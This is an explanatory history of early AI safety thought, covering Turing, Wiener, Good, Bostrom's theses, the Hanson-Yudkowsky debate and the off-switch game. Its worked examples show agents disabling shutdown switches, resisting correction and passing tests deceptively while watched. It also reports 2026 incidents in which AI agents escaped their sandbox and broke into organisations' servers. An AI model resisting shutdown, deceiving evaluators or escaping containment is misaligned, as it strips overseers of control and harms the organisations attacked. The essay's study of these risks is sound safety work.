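# The early case for AI safety work and the people who pursued it: Yudkowsky, Legg, Musk

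## What is AI safety work, and who first called for it?

AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, through accident or misuse. Governments, universities and companies now employ people to do this work, but hardly anyone did it in 2000. Around that year, a few people began to argue that humans might one day build machines more capable than themselves, that such machines could be disastrous, and that somebody should work out how to make them safe well before they were built. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first institute devoted to the problem. Shane Legg, who shared the worry, later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Elon Musk became involved more than a decade after Yudkowsky, funded safety research and co-founded OpenAI.

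### The basic terms

The plainest illustration of the problem is older than any of these organisations. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory follows his instruction and makes so many bottles that he goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner wanted a profitable business but told the factory only to make bottles, so it ruined him without any malfunction or attack.

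Alignment, the part of AI safety that deals with this gap, concerns making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, count a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity matters because a system perfectly aligned with a blackmailer is still a danger to everyone else. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to make AI safe. Much safety work also has little to do with anyone's intentions, such as monitoring systems in use or making them harder to attack.

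Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sets a lower bar, requiring AI to equal or exceed human intelligence in "a wide variety of cognitive tasks". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. That definition, which Burden and colleagues quote, comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who deliberately left open how superintelligence would be built.

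An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The early advocates feared that a mistake like the factory owner's, which only bankrupted a bottle-maker, could pose such a risk if it were made with a system so capable that nobody could correct it afterwards.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the closed-off environment meant to contain them and hacked into several organisations' servers through security flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic, a rival company, disclosed the same year that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems, though with basic techniques.

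### Turing in 1951

Novelists and playwrights wrote about the dangers of AI before computer scientists did. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, begins its history with Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. Among computer scientists, the usual starting point is Alan Turing's talk *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951.

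Most of *Can Digital Computers Think?* is about whether a machine could think at all. Turing based his argument on what he called universality, a digital computer's ability to imitate any other calculating machine if it has enough storage and speed and the right program. If a brain is a machine whose behaviour one could in principle calculate, then a computer could imitate a brain too. He guessed that this would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the computer then running at Manchester, or much better storage, and a program that nobody yet knew how to write. He also disputed the view, which he traced to the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine does only what we know how to order it to do. He agreed that a machine follows our orders, but said we can give them without knowing what they will lead to, just as we can grow a plant from seed without understanding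 germination.

Turing turned to consequences only near the end. A machine that thinks might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humans as a species would feel greatly humbled. He compared this prospect with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which worries nobody because it is millions of years away, if it ever happens. If machines superseded us at all, they would almost certainly do so within the next thousand years, which made the prospect "remote but not astronomically remote". Speakers on the subject usually reassured their audience that no machine could imitate some particular human trait, but Turing declined to do so.

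This warning is mild. The harm Turing describes is closer to a loss of standing than to a catastrophe, he treats the off switch as if it would work, and he recommends no precautions. He was blunter in a second radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), which he gave on a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes his remark from that talk that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

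### Wiener in 1960

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He gave his warning in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May. It is the stronger of the two warnings, largely because it doesn't depend on machines that outthink us. Wiener could point to existing programs that learned to play checkers (draughts) and beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such a program reviews a record of past games and adjusts the weight it gives to factors such as pieces and mobility. It so arrives at a policy that its programmer did not write and may not understand.

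Wiener thought the real danger was speed. People control things by feedback: they act, see what happens and correct. If a machine acts faster than its operators can take in what it is doing, they may be able to switch it off but not realize until too late that they should. Whether or not Wiener had Turing's talk in mind, this is a good answer to the suggestion about turning off the power. The owner of the bottle factory had the same problem. He could have stopped the line on any day of those six months, but he didn't know that he should.

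Wiener worried more about the use of such machines in war. Nobody can train a machine on a record of nuclear wars, so its makers would have to train it on a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. Wiener compared this danger to folk tales, including the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once we have started it, we must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

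Wiener did not think obedience offered an easy solution either. He observed that slaveholders wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, and that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He offered a general remedy, which was that our understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance. This is roughly what many safety researchers now attempt, but Wiener proposed no programme of work to achieve it.

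### Why no research programme followed

One of the sharpest replies came from Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known checkers program. In a passage published in *Science* that September and reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, he argued, and any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified, given how much good computers had done, and described Wiener's later writings as showing an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

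Given the record up to 1981, that was a reasonable judgement. But Samuel's argument doesn't account for the bottle factory, which also has no will and still ruins its owner by carrying out his intention exactly as he specified it.

Most AI researchers didn't respond to Wiener. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of more recent work, attributes this mainly to their belief that the risks of autonomous AI lay far in the future. That belief grew stronger after the "AI winter" of the 1970s and 1980s, when progress disappointed and funders withdrew, and researchers spent their time on algorithms and particular tasks. This explanation fits the later decades better than the earlier ones. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that reviewed histories of the field, got the impression that some of the first AI researchers, from about 1956, expected human-level machines within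 a couple of decades, which would have given them good reason to take up Wiener's question.

Some of them did take it up briefly, at a conference in June 1972 at a villa on Lake Como. Powell (2023) reconstructed the event from archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, had secured Rockefeller Foundation support to bring together ten men, nearly all from AI research and related industries, to discuss the social implications of their work. Their list of risks, which has aged well, included loss of control "through inability to understand complex systems", aids for "political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. In a questionnaire, Michie asked them, among other things, whether the risk of an eventual machine "take-over" was significant.

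The group then put the matter off. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, held that it was "too early to speculate", and the group signed a closing statement that committed nobody to further work. Powell considers McCarthy's plea disingenuous, since the same men were willing to forecast the future of their machines. She argues that they delayed because of threats to their funding and their own politically coloured expectations. Their motive is harder to establish than the delay, but this group, at least, can't have delayed out of ignorance of the danger.

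Another, simpler reason may be that researchers had very little to work on. Turing had admitted in his talk that almost no research existed on how to program a machine to think, and it is hard to make a design safe before it exists. Burden and colleagues regard most thought on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative, and they date more rigorous reasoning, with tools from decision theory, to the years that followed. There was also no organisation dedicated to the question. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* starts its period of safety organisations in 2000, and *History of AI Risk Thought* dates the start of Yudkowsky's institute to July of that year.

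### Three people and four activities

Yudkowsky was twenty that summer, a self-taught American who had never attended high school. He set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013) to build what he called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI designed to have reliably good effects on humanity. He later became one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence at all.

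Legg, a New Zealander, helped popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s and wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), on the theory of very capable machines. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Legg became its chief AGI scientist.

Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, brought money and a very large audience to AI safety. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the gift in its chronology of the field. Musk also co-founded OpenAI in 2015.

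The phrase "working on AI safety" covers several different activities. Some people warn the public, to try to change what people believe and what governments do. Researchers try to find out how to make a system safe, or whether that is possible. Donors can pay for that research without doing any themselves, and without having a view on which approach will succeed.

Founding an organisation is the most ambiguous of the four, because the organisation may study a dangerous technology or may build it, hoping to do so more carefully than others would. MIRI ended up studying the technology, while DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build it. So someone can consistently think that Yudkowsky's warnings were sound but his research was a dead end, or that Musk's donation was useful but OpenAI was a mistake.

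| Activity | Yudkowsky | Legg | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the public | His main activity in recent years, including a 2023 article in *Time* and a 2025 book | Occasionally: a 2011 interview, and a signature on the 2023 statement on extinction risk | Often, from 2014 |
| Doing research | Friendly AI, and how to keep a system open to correction | Theory of machine intelligence; later led DeepMind's safety work | None |
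| Paying for research | Not as a donor | Not as a donor | $10 million in 2015, and early money for OpenAI |
| Founding organisations | Singularity Institute | DeepMind | OpenAI, and later xAI |

### Chronology, 2000 to 2026

- **2000:** Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- **2005:** Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- **2010:** Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman found DeepMind.
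- **2012:** Martin Rees, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.
- **2014:** Google buys DeepMind, and Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute and co-founds OpenAI.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2023:** Legg and many other researchers sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
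- **2025:** Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **2026:** OpenAI's agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

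## Why would a very capable machine be dangerous?

Wiener's bottle factory shows how an obedient machine can ruin its owner, but a bankrupt bottle-maker is a long way from a catastrophe for humanity. To get from one to the other, the early advocates relied on five claims:

1. Machines can come to exceed humans in general intelligence, perhaps quickly.
2. Greater intelligence does not by itself bring good goals.
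3. Most goals give a machine reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Human values are hard to specify.
5. The work of making such machines safe must therefore start early.

A machine could be dangerous without being conscious or resenting us. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, explicitly did not assume that intelligent machines would have consciousness or humanlike intentions. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that a computer running a program doesn't really understand anything. They may be right, but such a machine could still plan well and do harm.

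### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the first claim its usual form. He had described the idea in 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), but people cite the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

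Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and much of the paper is about how the brain works. He mentions the danger only in a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention we need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted him in the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

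Good's argument shows that each improvement could lead to further improvement, but it doesn't settle how fast, because each generation of machines might be harder to design than the last. Yudkowsky debated the likely speed with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in late 2008 on the blog they then shared. Their posts later became a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in which "foom" means a very rapid rise in an AI's capabilities.

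Yudkowsky distinguished the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, which did not improve natural selection, and human brains produced science, which has barely altered the brain. Through nearly all of history, the improver stayed much the same. Yudkowsky allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which changed how natural selection worked. He argued that an AI that could rewrite its whole design would go further, because no part of the improver would stay fixed. He compared the change to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. A graph of the labourer's progress is a straight line at constant speed, but it would be an exponential curve if his speed were proportional to the distance he had already covered.

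The disagreement can be expressed as an equation. Suppose an AI's capability *x* grows at the rate *dx/dt = kxᵃ*, where *k* is a constant and *a* measures how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. If *a* is 1, growth is exponential, like that of an economy. If *a* is above 1, the equation gives infinite capability in a finite time. No real machine could reach that, but the result does imply extreme acceleration. If *a* is below 1, returns diminish and growth is slower than exponential. Good's argument shows little more than that *a* is above zero.

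Hanson thought that Yudkowsky had picked out one feedback loop and neglected everything that works against it. He observed that dozens of factors speed each other up in real economies, and that the result is usually steady exponential growth with rare jumps. His favourite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, led a skilled team on that plan, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. These tools did not make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would improve it only about a million-fold, which Hanson judged nowhere near enough to take over the world.

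Yudkowsky replied that human intelligence can't be near any limit. Neurons run at less than a millionth the speed of transistors, and our reasoning has obvious flaws that a designer could correct. Hanson answered with the good point that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to make a car.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Hanson thought that historical trends pointed to a possible transition within the next century, over several years, to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. He mainly doubted that one project would race ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky held that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years rather than a week. He also pointed out that AIs that kept pace with one another could leave humans behind as a group, and might then find it easy to exclude us from their arrangements. Hanson disagreed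 because he thought the AIs would depend on laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to wreck those institutions by exterminating people. His objections count against a single machine surpassing humans before anybody can react, but machines may well surpass humans even if he is right on every point.

### Intelligence without good goals

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If this claim, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is right, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise enough to be safe. By intelligence Bostrom meant only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On that definition the thesis is hard to deny, since an agent could use great planning skill to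 count the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed a few exceptions. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would soon lose its intelligence, and a very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal.

Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks of them, can object that a superintelligence would presumably discover those facts, as it would discover the facts of physics. If anyone who fully grasps that cruelty is wrong must be moved to avoid it, a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good without our help.

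Bostrom argued that a very capable machine might not act morally even if moral realism is true. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, so if he was right, a machine could know every moral fact and not care. If Hume was wrong, the machine might still have other desires strong enough to override what it knew. It might also plan superbly but lack whatever other faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except for those on a future Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. He will choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and we would predict what he will do from his planning and his preferences.

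These answers work, but they only defend a claim about what is possible. Bostrom said in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. To justify a warning, one must also show that the goals developers actually produce will often be bad. Bostrom expected this because he thought a machine that cares only about the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that cares about human welfare. That was more persuasive when people imagined programmers writing a goal by hand. Developers now train systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so these systems are hardly a random draw from all possible minds. They may still end up with bad goals, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't establish how often.

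### Resources and the off switch

The American computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot built to play chess could cause harm. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, even if nobody programmed it to do so. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained that a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. He added that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, though some members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

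Bostrom generalised the point into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples were survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He thought that for software, keeping its goals was in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself can lose one copy and still pursue its goal, but if somebody changes that goal, nothing will be left working towards the old one. Such an agent would therefore have reason to resist correction as well as shutdown.

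Even a modest goal could lead a machine to use more and more resources. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check makes success very slightly more certain, so the agent has no reason to stop if there is nothing else it would rather do. Humans might get in its way, and Bostrom noted that we are also made of material it could use.

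He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" for these tendencies because it suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, not because they have a drive to file them. A system also doesn't need a will, which Samuel thought machines lacked, to select the plan that scores highest.

In a simple example, an agent earns 1 point a day for 100 days. There is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off at the start, and the agent can give up 2 points to disable the switch. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 points. If it disables the switch, its total is 100 − 2 = 98 points. An agent that maximises its expected points will therefore disable the switch, even though its goal contains nothing about survival.

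The agent gains by disabling the switch if doing so loses it fewer points than the chance of shutdown multiplied by the points at stake. Here that product is 10. Agents with short tasks have much less to lose from shutdown. If the job lasted only 10 days, the agent would expect 9 points from leaving the switch alone and 8 from disabling it, so it would leave it alone.

Some philosophers have recently objected to the step from "goals can be anything" to "most goals favour the same means". An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Opening an intact umbrella makes sense for someone who wants to stay dry, but not for someone who wants to get wet. If possible goals are as varied as Bostrom says, we can't assume that resources or survival would promote most of them. Some agents will have goals they can complete in a few days, and an agent could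 even have the goal of being switched off.

This is a fair objection to any claim about nearly all possible goals. It is weaker against a claim about the goals that developers are likely to choose, because people want machines that can carry out long, open-ended jobs, and staying on and having plenty of resources help with those jobs. Bostrom also acknowledged that an agent may not bother to collect raw materials if it lacks the technology to turn them into something useful, and that an agent with equally powerful rivals may find that they have already taken everything.

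Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed a different solution in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their agent's goal is to satisfy its human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. When the human reaches for the switch, the agent can infer that it was probably about to do harm.

In the earlier example, suppose now that the 100 days of work has a 90% chance of being worth 100 points to the owner and a 10% chance of doing 100 points of damage. The agent can't tell which it will be, but the owner can, and will switch the agent off only if the work is harmful. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 90 points. Disabling it is now worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) − 2 = 78 points, so the agent does better to leave it alone.

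Let *U* be the value to the human of the agent's proposed action. If the agent goes ahead, it expects *E[U]*, the average value of *U*. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it defers to a human who knows *U* and allows only beneficial actions, it expects *E[max(U, 0)]*, which is never less than either. Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks its action could either help or do harm.

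Real owners make mistakes, however. The agent in the example will leave the switch alone only if it thinks that at least 40% of shutdowns would be justified:

| What the agent believes about a shutdown | Leaves the switch alone | Disables it |
|---|---|---|
| The work is certainly good, so it is always a mistake | 90 | 98 |
| It is justified one time in four | 90 | 93 |
| It is justified half the time | 90 | 88 |
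| It is always justified | 90 | 78 |

An agent comes closer to disabling the switch as it grows more confident about what its owner wants or less impressed by its owner's judgement, so uncertainty helps only while the agent remains uncertain. The proposal also assumes that someone can build an agent that aims at what its owner really wants and has the right doubts about what that is, which is a large part of the problem the designers set out to solve.

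### Saying what we want

Wiener's factory owner failed to specify even a simple commercial aim, and Yudkowsky thought the difficulty was far worse for a machine with great power over human lives. In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky returned several times to what a Friendly AI should value. Yudkowsky held that no English sentence such as "make people happy" could describe those values, and that programmers should not write in their own favourite ideals either. In 2004 he had proposed an alternative called coherent extrapolated volition, in which the machine would work out what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster, and then act where those wishes agree. The proposal was roundabout, and nobody knew how to program it.

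He also denied that testing could settle whether a machine had the right values. Bostrom's paper explains why, using the example of an agent that cares only about the digits of pi. While humans are in charge, the agent may find that behaving well is the best way to get more digits, and it would then pass its tests. If it later expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour would change at once.

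A machine able to outwit us would understand what the factory owner meant. A present-day language model can already explain his mistake easily. But a machine can understand what people want without adopting it as a goal, just as a fraudster understands what his victims want. The hard part is making the machine pursue the values it can already describe, which developers may or may not find easier than writing those values down.

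Hanson had a more radical objection: nobody needs to solve this problem. People with different values get along because law and property rights make cooperation worthwhile. We let people keep pit bulls, he argued, if they can pay for the harm the dogs do, and an AI developer should likewise have to show, perhaps through insurance, that it could cover plausible damage. Insurers who feared a large claim would insist on tests and slow development down. This seems a sensible way to handle most AI systems, but it fails for a machine powerful enough to ignore the courts, and no insurer can pay out after human extinction. The disagreement about values therefore depends on the earlier one about whether any machine, or group of machines, could get that far ahead.

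Hanson and Yudkowsky also differed over how much a change of values would matter. Hanson expected our descendants' values to drift as ours have, and did not mind much. He imagined a society of copied minds in which people are only mildly upset by death because many recent copies of them survive. Yudkowsky asked what good Hanson expected to find in a future where almost nobody valued what we value. People who are as untroubled by this drift as Hanson was will think a machine with slightly wrong values is a much smaller disaster than Yudkowsky did.

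### Start now or wait?

Hanson clearly stated the case for starting early, although he rejects it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he explained that if powerful AI appears suddenly, in one place, and nobody can influence it afterwards, then all the useful work has to be done beforehand. Since nobody can predict when it will arrive, the work has to start now. Suppose that AI is 200 years away on average but equally likely to arrive in any year. The chance that it arrives next year is then 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify doing something. The case is stronger if safety research is slow. If the research takes 20 years and begins today, the chance that AI arrives before it is finished is about 9.5%.

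Hanson doesn't expect AI to arrive like that, because innovation mostly comes in small steps. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and in every academic field the few most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. If AI progresses in the same way, people will see real problems before it is too late to deal with them. He also sees advantages in waiting, since later researchers will know what the machines look like and how people use them, and will have more money to spend. He thinks useful safety work usually deals with concrete designs, and he worries that people who raise the alarm too soon will teach the public to ignore it when the danger is real.

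Hanson's interviewers suggested that building up a field of researchers might be worthwhile even if AI is far off, since some of the problems they study now will probably recur. Hanson asked them to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the task of preparing for nuclear war or social media addiction. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, had made a similar comparison in 2015. He said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

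Both comparisons assume that the danger is very distant. Hanson put AI at least a century away, and perhaps several, but he was speaking three years before ChatGPT. By his own rule, people should start building a field when the time left roughly matches the time it takes to build one. If building the field takes 20 years and AGI might be 20 years away, he should favour starting now. His point about concrete designs is stronger, because researchers who start before anyone knows how AGI will work may spend years studying designs that nobody builds.

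Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a useful warning. In 2008 Hanson suggested that if an AI's rise took two years and became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that people have kept secrets for two years before. Even if the project is public, somebody has to recognise the danger and be able to stop it.

### A danger from obedient machines

A very capable machine could be dangerous because it does things its owner never wanted, but it could also be a disaster for everyone else if it did exactly what its owner wanted.

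Rulers and companies today depend on many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall, and employees can quit or talk to the press. An AGI could do the work of all of them, so its owner would no longer need their cooperation. If that AGI were also far more capable than anyone else's, there might be no check left on the owner's power. Musk later gave a version of this argument as a reason for founding OpenAI.

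Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about this, using Yudkowsky's own plan as the example. Hanson said that most people who thought someone could build an AI to take over the world would see the attempt as an act of war, however benevolent the builder said its values would be. Yudkowsky protested that he wanted to impose humanity's considered wishes, not his own. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky would still be choosing the procedure for determining those wishes. Yudkowsky then compared himself to someone who divides a pie fairly when he could take all of it. Hanson's argument still seems stronger, because the people who would have to live with the result had not agreed to let anyone else divide the pie.

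A critic of the power argument can say that no owner will get so far ahead. Hanson listed several things that keep competitors close, including leaks of information, common technical standards, antitrust law and firms that own shares in each other. He thought farming and industry produced much less dominant winners than the origin of life did, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. If the same holds for AGI, several owners of similar strength might keep one another in check. That would do less to protect the rest of the population, who would own nothing comparable and whose labour the owners would no longer need.

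Success at alignment makes the danger of tyranny worse, because a machine that reliably obeys is more useful to a tyrant. Spreading AGI widely would guard against a monopoly, but more people could then make a fatal mistake with it. People who take the dangers of AGI equally seriously may therefore want quite different policies, depending on whether they fear tyrants or accidents more.

### Which conclusions need all five claims

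The most alarming conclusion is that AGI will probably end in catastrophe unless people start safety work at once. It depends on all five claims, read as claims about what is likely. Bostrom's two theses are weaker, so anyone who draws this conclusion also needs a reason to expect that the machines people actually build will have bad goals.

Other conclusions require assuming much less. There is reason to doubt that an off switch will be enough if an agent with a long-term goal may have reason to avoid shutdown and may be able to act on it. The agent doesn't have to exceed humans at anything else. Wiener's warning that a machine can do great harm by following its instructions depends only on the difficulty of specifying what we want, and he made it in 1960 with a checkers program as his evidence. Hanson agreed that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, so one can reject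 the case for starting early and still think someone will have to do the work.

The argument from concentrated power depends only on part of the first claim, that machines will come to do most of what people can do, and on the assumption that a few people will control them. It would hold even if Yudkowsky and Bostrom were entirely wrong about machines' goals.

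## Why did Yudkowsky turn from speeding up AI to warning against it?

At twenty, Yudkowsky wanted somebody to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and he expected it to be good without anyone designing it to be. He has changed his mind twice since then. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that a superintelligence would kill everyone unless its designers gave it the right goals, so he set out to design one that had them. Around 2020 he and his colleagues concluded that nobody was likely to learn how to give it those goals in time, and they now ask governments to stop everyone from building one.

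### The plan of January 2000

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained how to reach the Singularity, his term for the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and set off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build a superintelligence because he feared nanotechnology, which would let people build machines atom by atom. He thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and that a superintelligence could prevent this if it came first. Under his plan, programmers around the world would develop the core software openly, as others had developed the Linux operating system, and a nonprofit institute would pay for a prototype and for the final project. He expected opposition,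 and wrote that supporters should be prepared to fight attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed. If American law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or even China.

Yudkowsky founded the institute that July with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. MIRI now describes its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI".

### The belief he gave up

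Yudkowsky already believed that a new technology could kill everyone, but he made an exception for AI because of a philosophical argument from about 1997. He later reconstructed that argument, with evident pain, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

Yudkowsky's early case for speeding up AI began with the question of whether life has any meaning. If it has none, he reasoned, no outcome is better than any other, so that possibility doesn't affect what we should do, and we can act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to say what the meaning is, so he thought we needed a superintelligence to find out. To the objection that the superintelligence would exterminate us, he answered that either extermination would be the right thing to do, or nothing is right or wrong, in which case building the machine wouldn't be wrong either.

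Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let *B* and *N* be the values of building and not building if it does. The advantage of building is then *p(B − N) + (1 − p)(0 − 0)*. The second term is zero, so whether building is better depends only on *B* and *N*, however small *p* is.

The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky had assumed that *B* was larger than *N*. He thought that pure reasoning could reveal what is right, and that any mind that discovered it would have to act on it. He later gave up the belief that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right and would know better than we do what that was. He still believed that superintelligence was possible and could be enormously good. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence does not bring good goals with it, came about a decade after Yudkowsky had reached much the same view.

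Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), when it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, presumably had that preference, and it seemed wrong to take his money for a project that ignored it. So Yudkowsky began to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality, in case it found none for itself.

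At first this changed little. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan. He dropped the idea of a huge open-source project but still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) spent more than 270 pages on how to design a Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky defined as a system that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is less clever than us or believes something false, because the AI might improve itself far beyond the human level. He also argued that designers should assume nobody could restrain it by force.

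Yudkowsky didn't want a fixed list of rules either. If fewer people die when cars drive on the left, a Friendly traffic controller should send cars to the left, whatever its programmers believed about road safety. An ideal Friendly AI would also correct its programmers' moral mistakes.

This was much more careful than the argument of 1997, but it kept some of the old optimism. Yudkowsky imagined a sceptic warning that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might turn the whole solar system into computers and exterminate us along the way. He replied that the story frightens people because they know the behaviour is unfriendly. He suggested that if an AI fully understood that judgement, its designers might not need to compromise. But an AI could understand the judgement fully and still not care about it.

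He hadn't changed his mind about governments. In the table of contents, he put minus signs beside both regulation and relinquishment (agreeing not to develop a technology at all).

### A story about a machine with no mind

Yudkowsky traced the real break to 2002 and a science-fiction story he never finished. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains that the story involved a mindless physical effect that made a certain outcome happen by forcing whatever earlier events would lead to it. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this third example made him see that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does so an optimization process.

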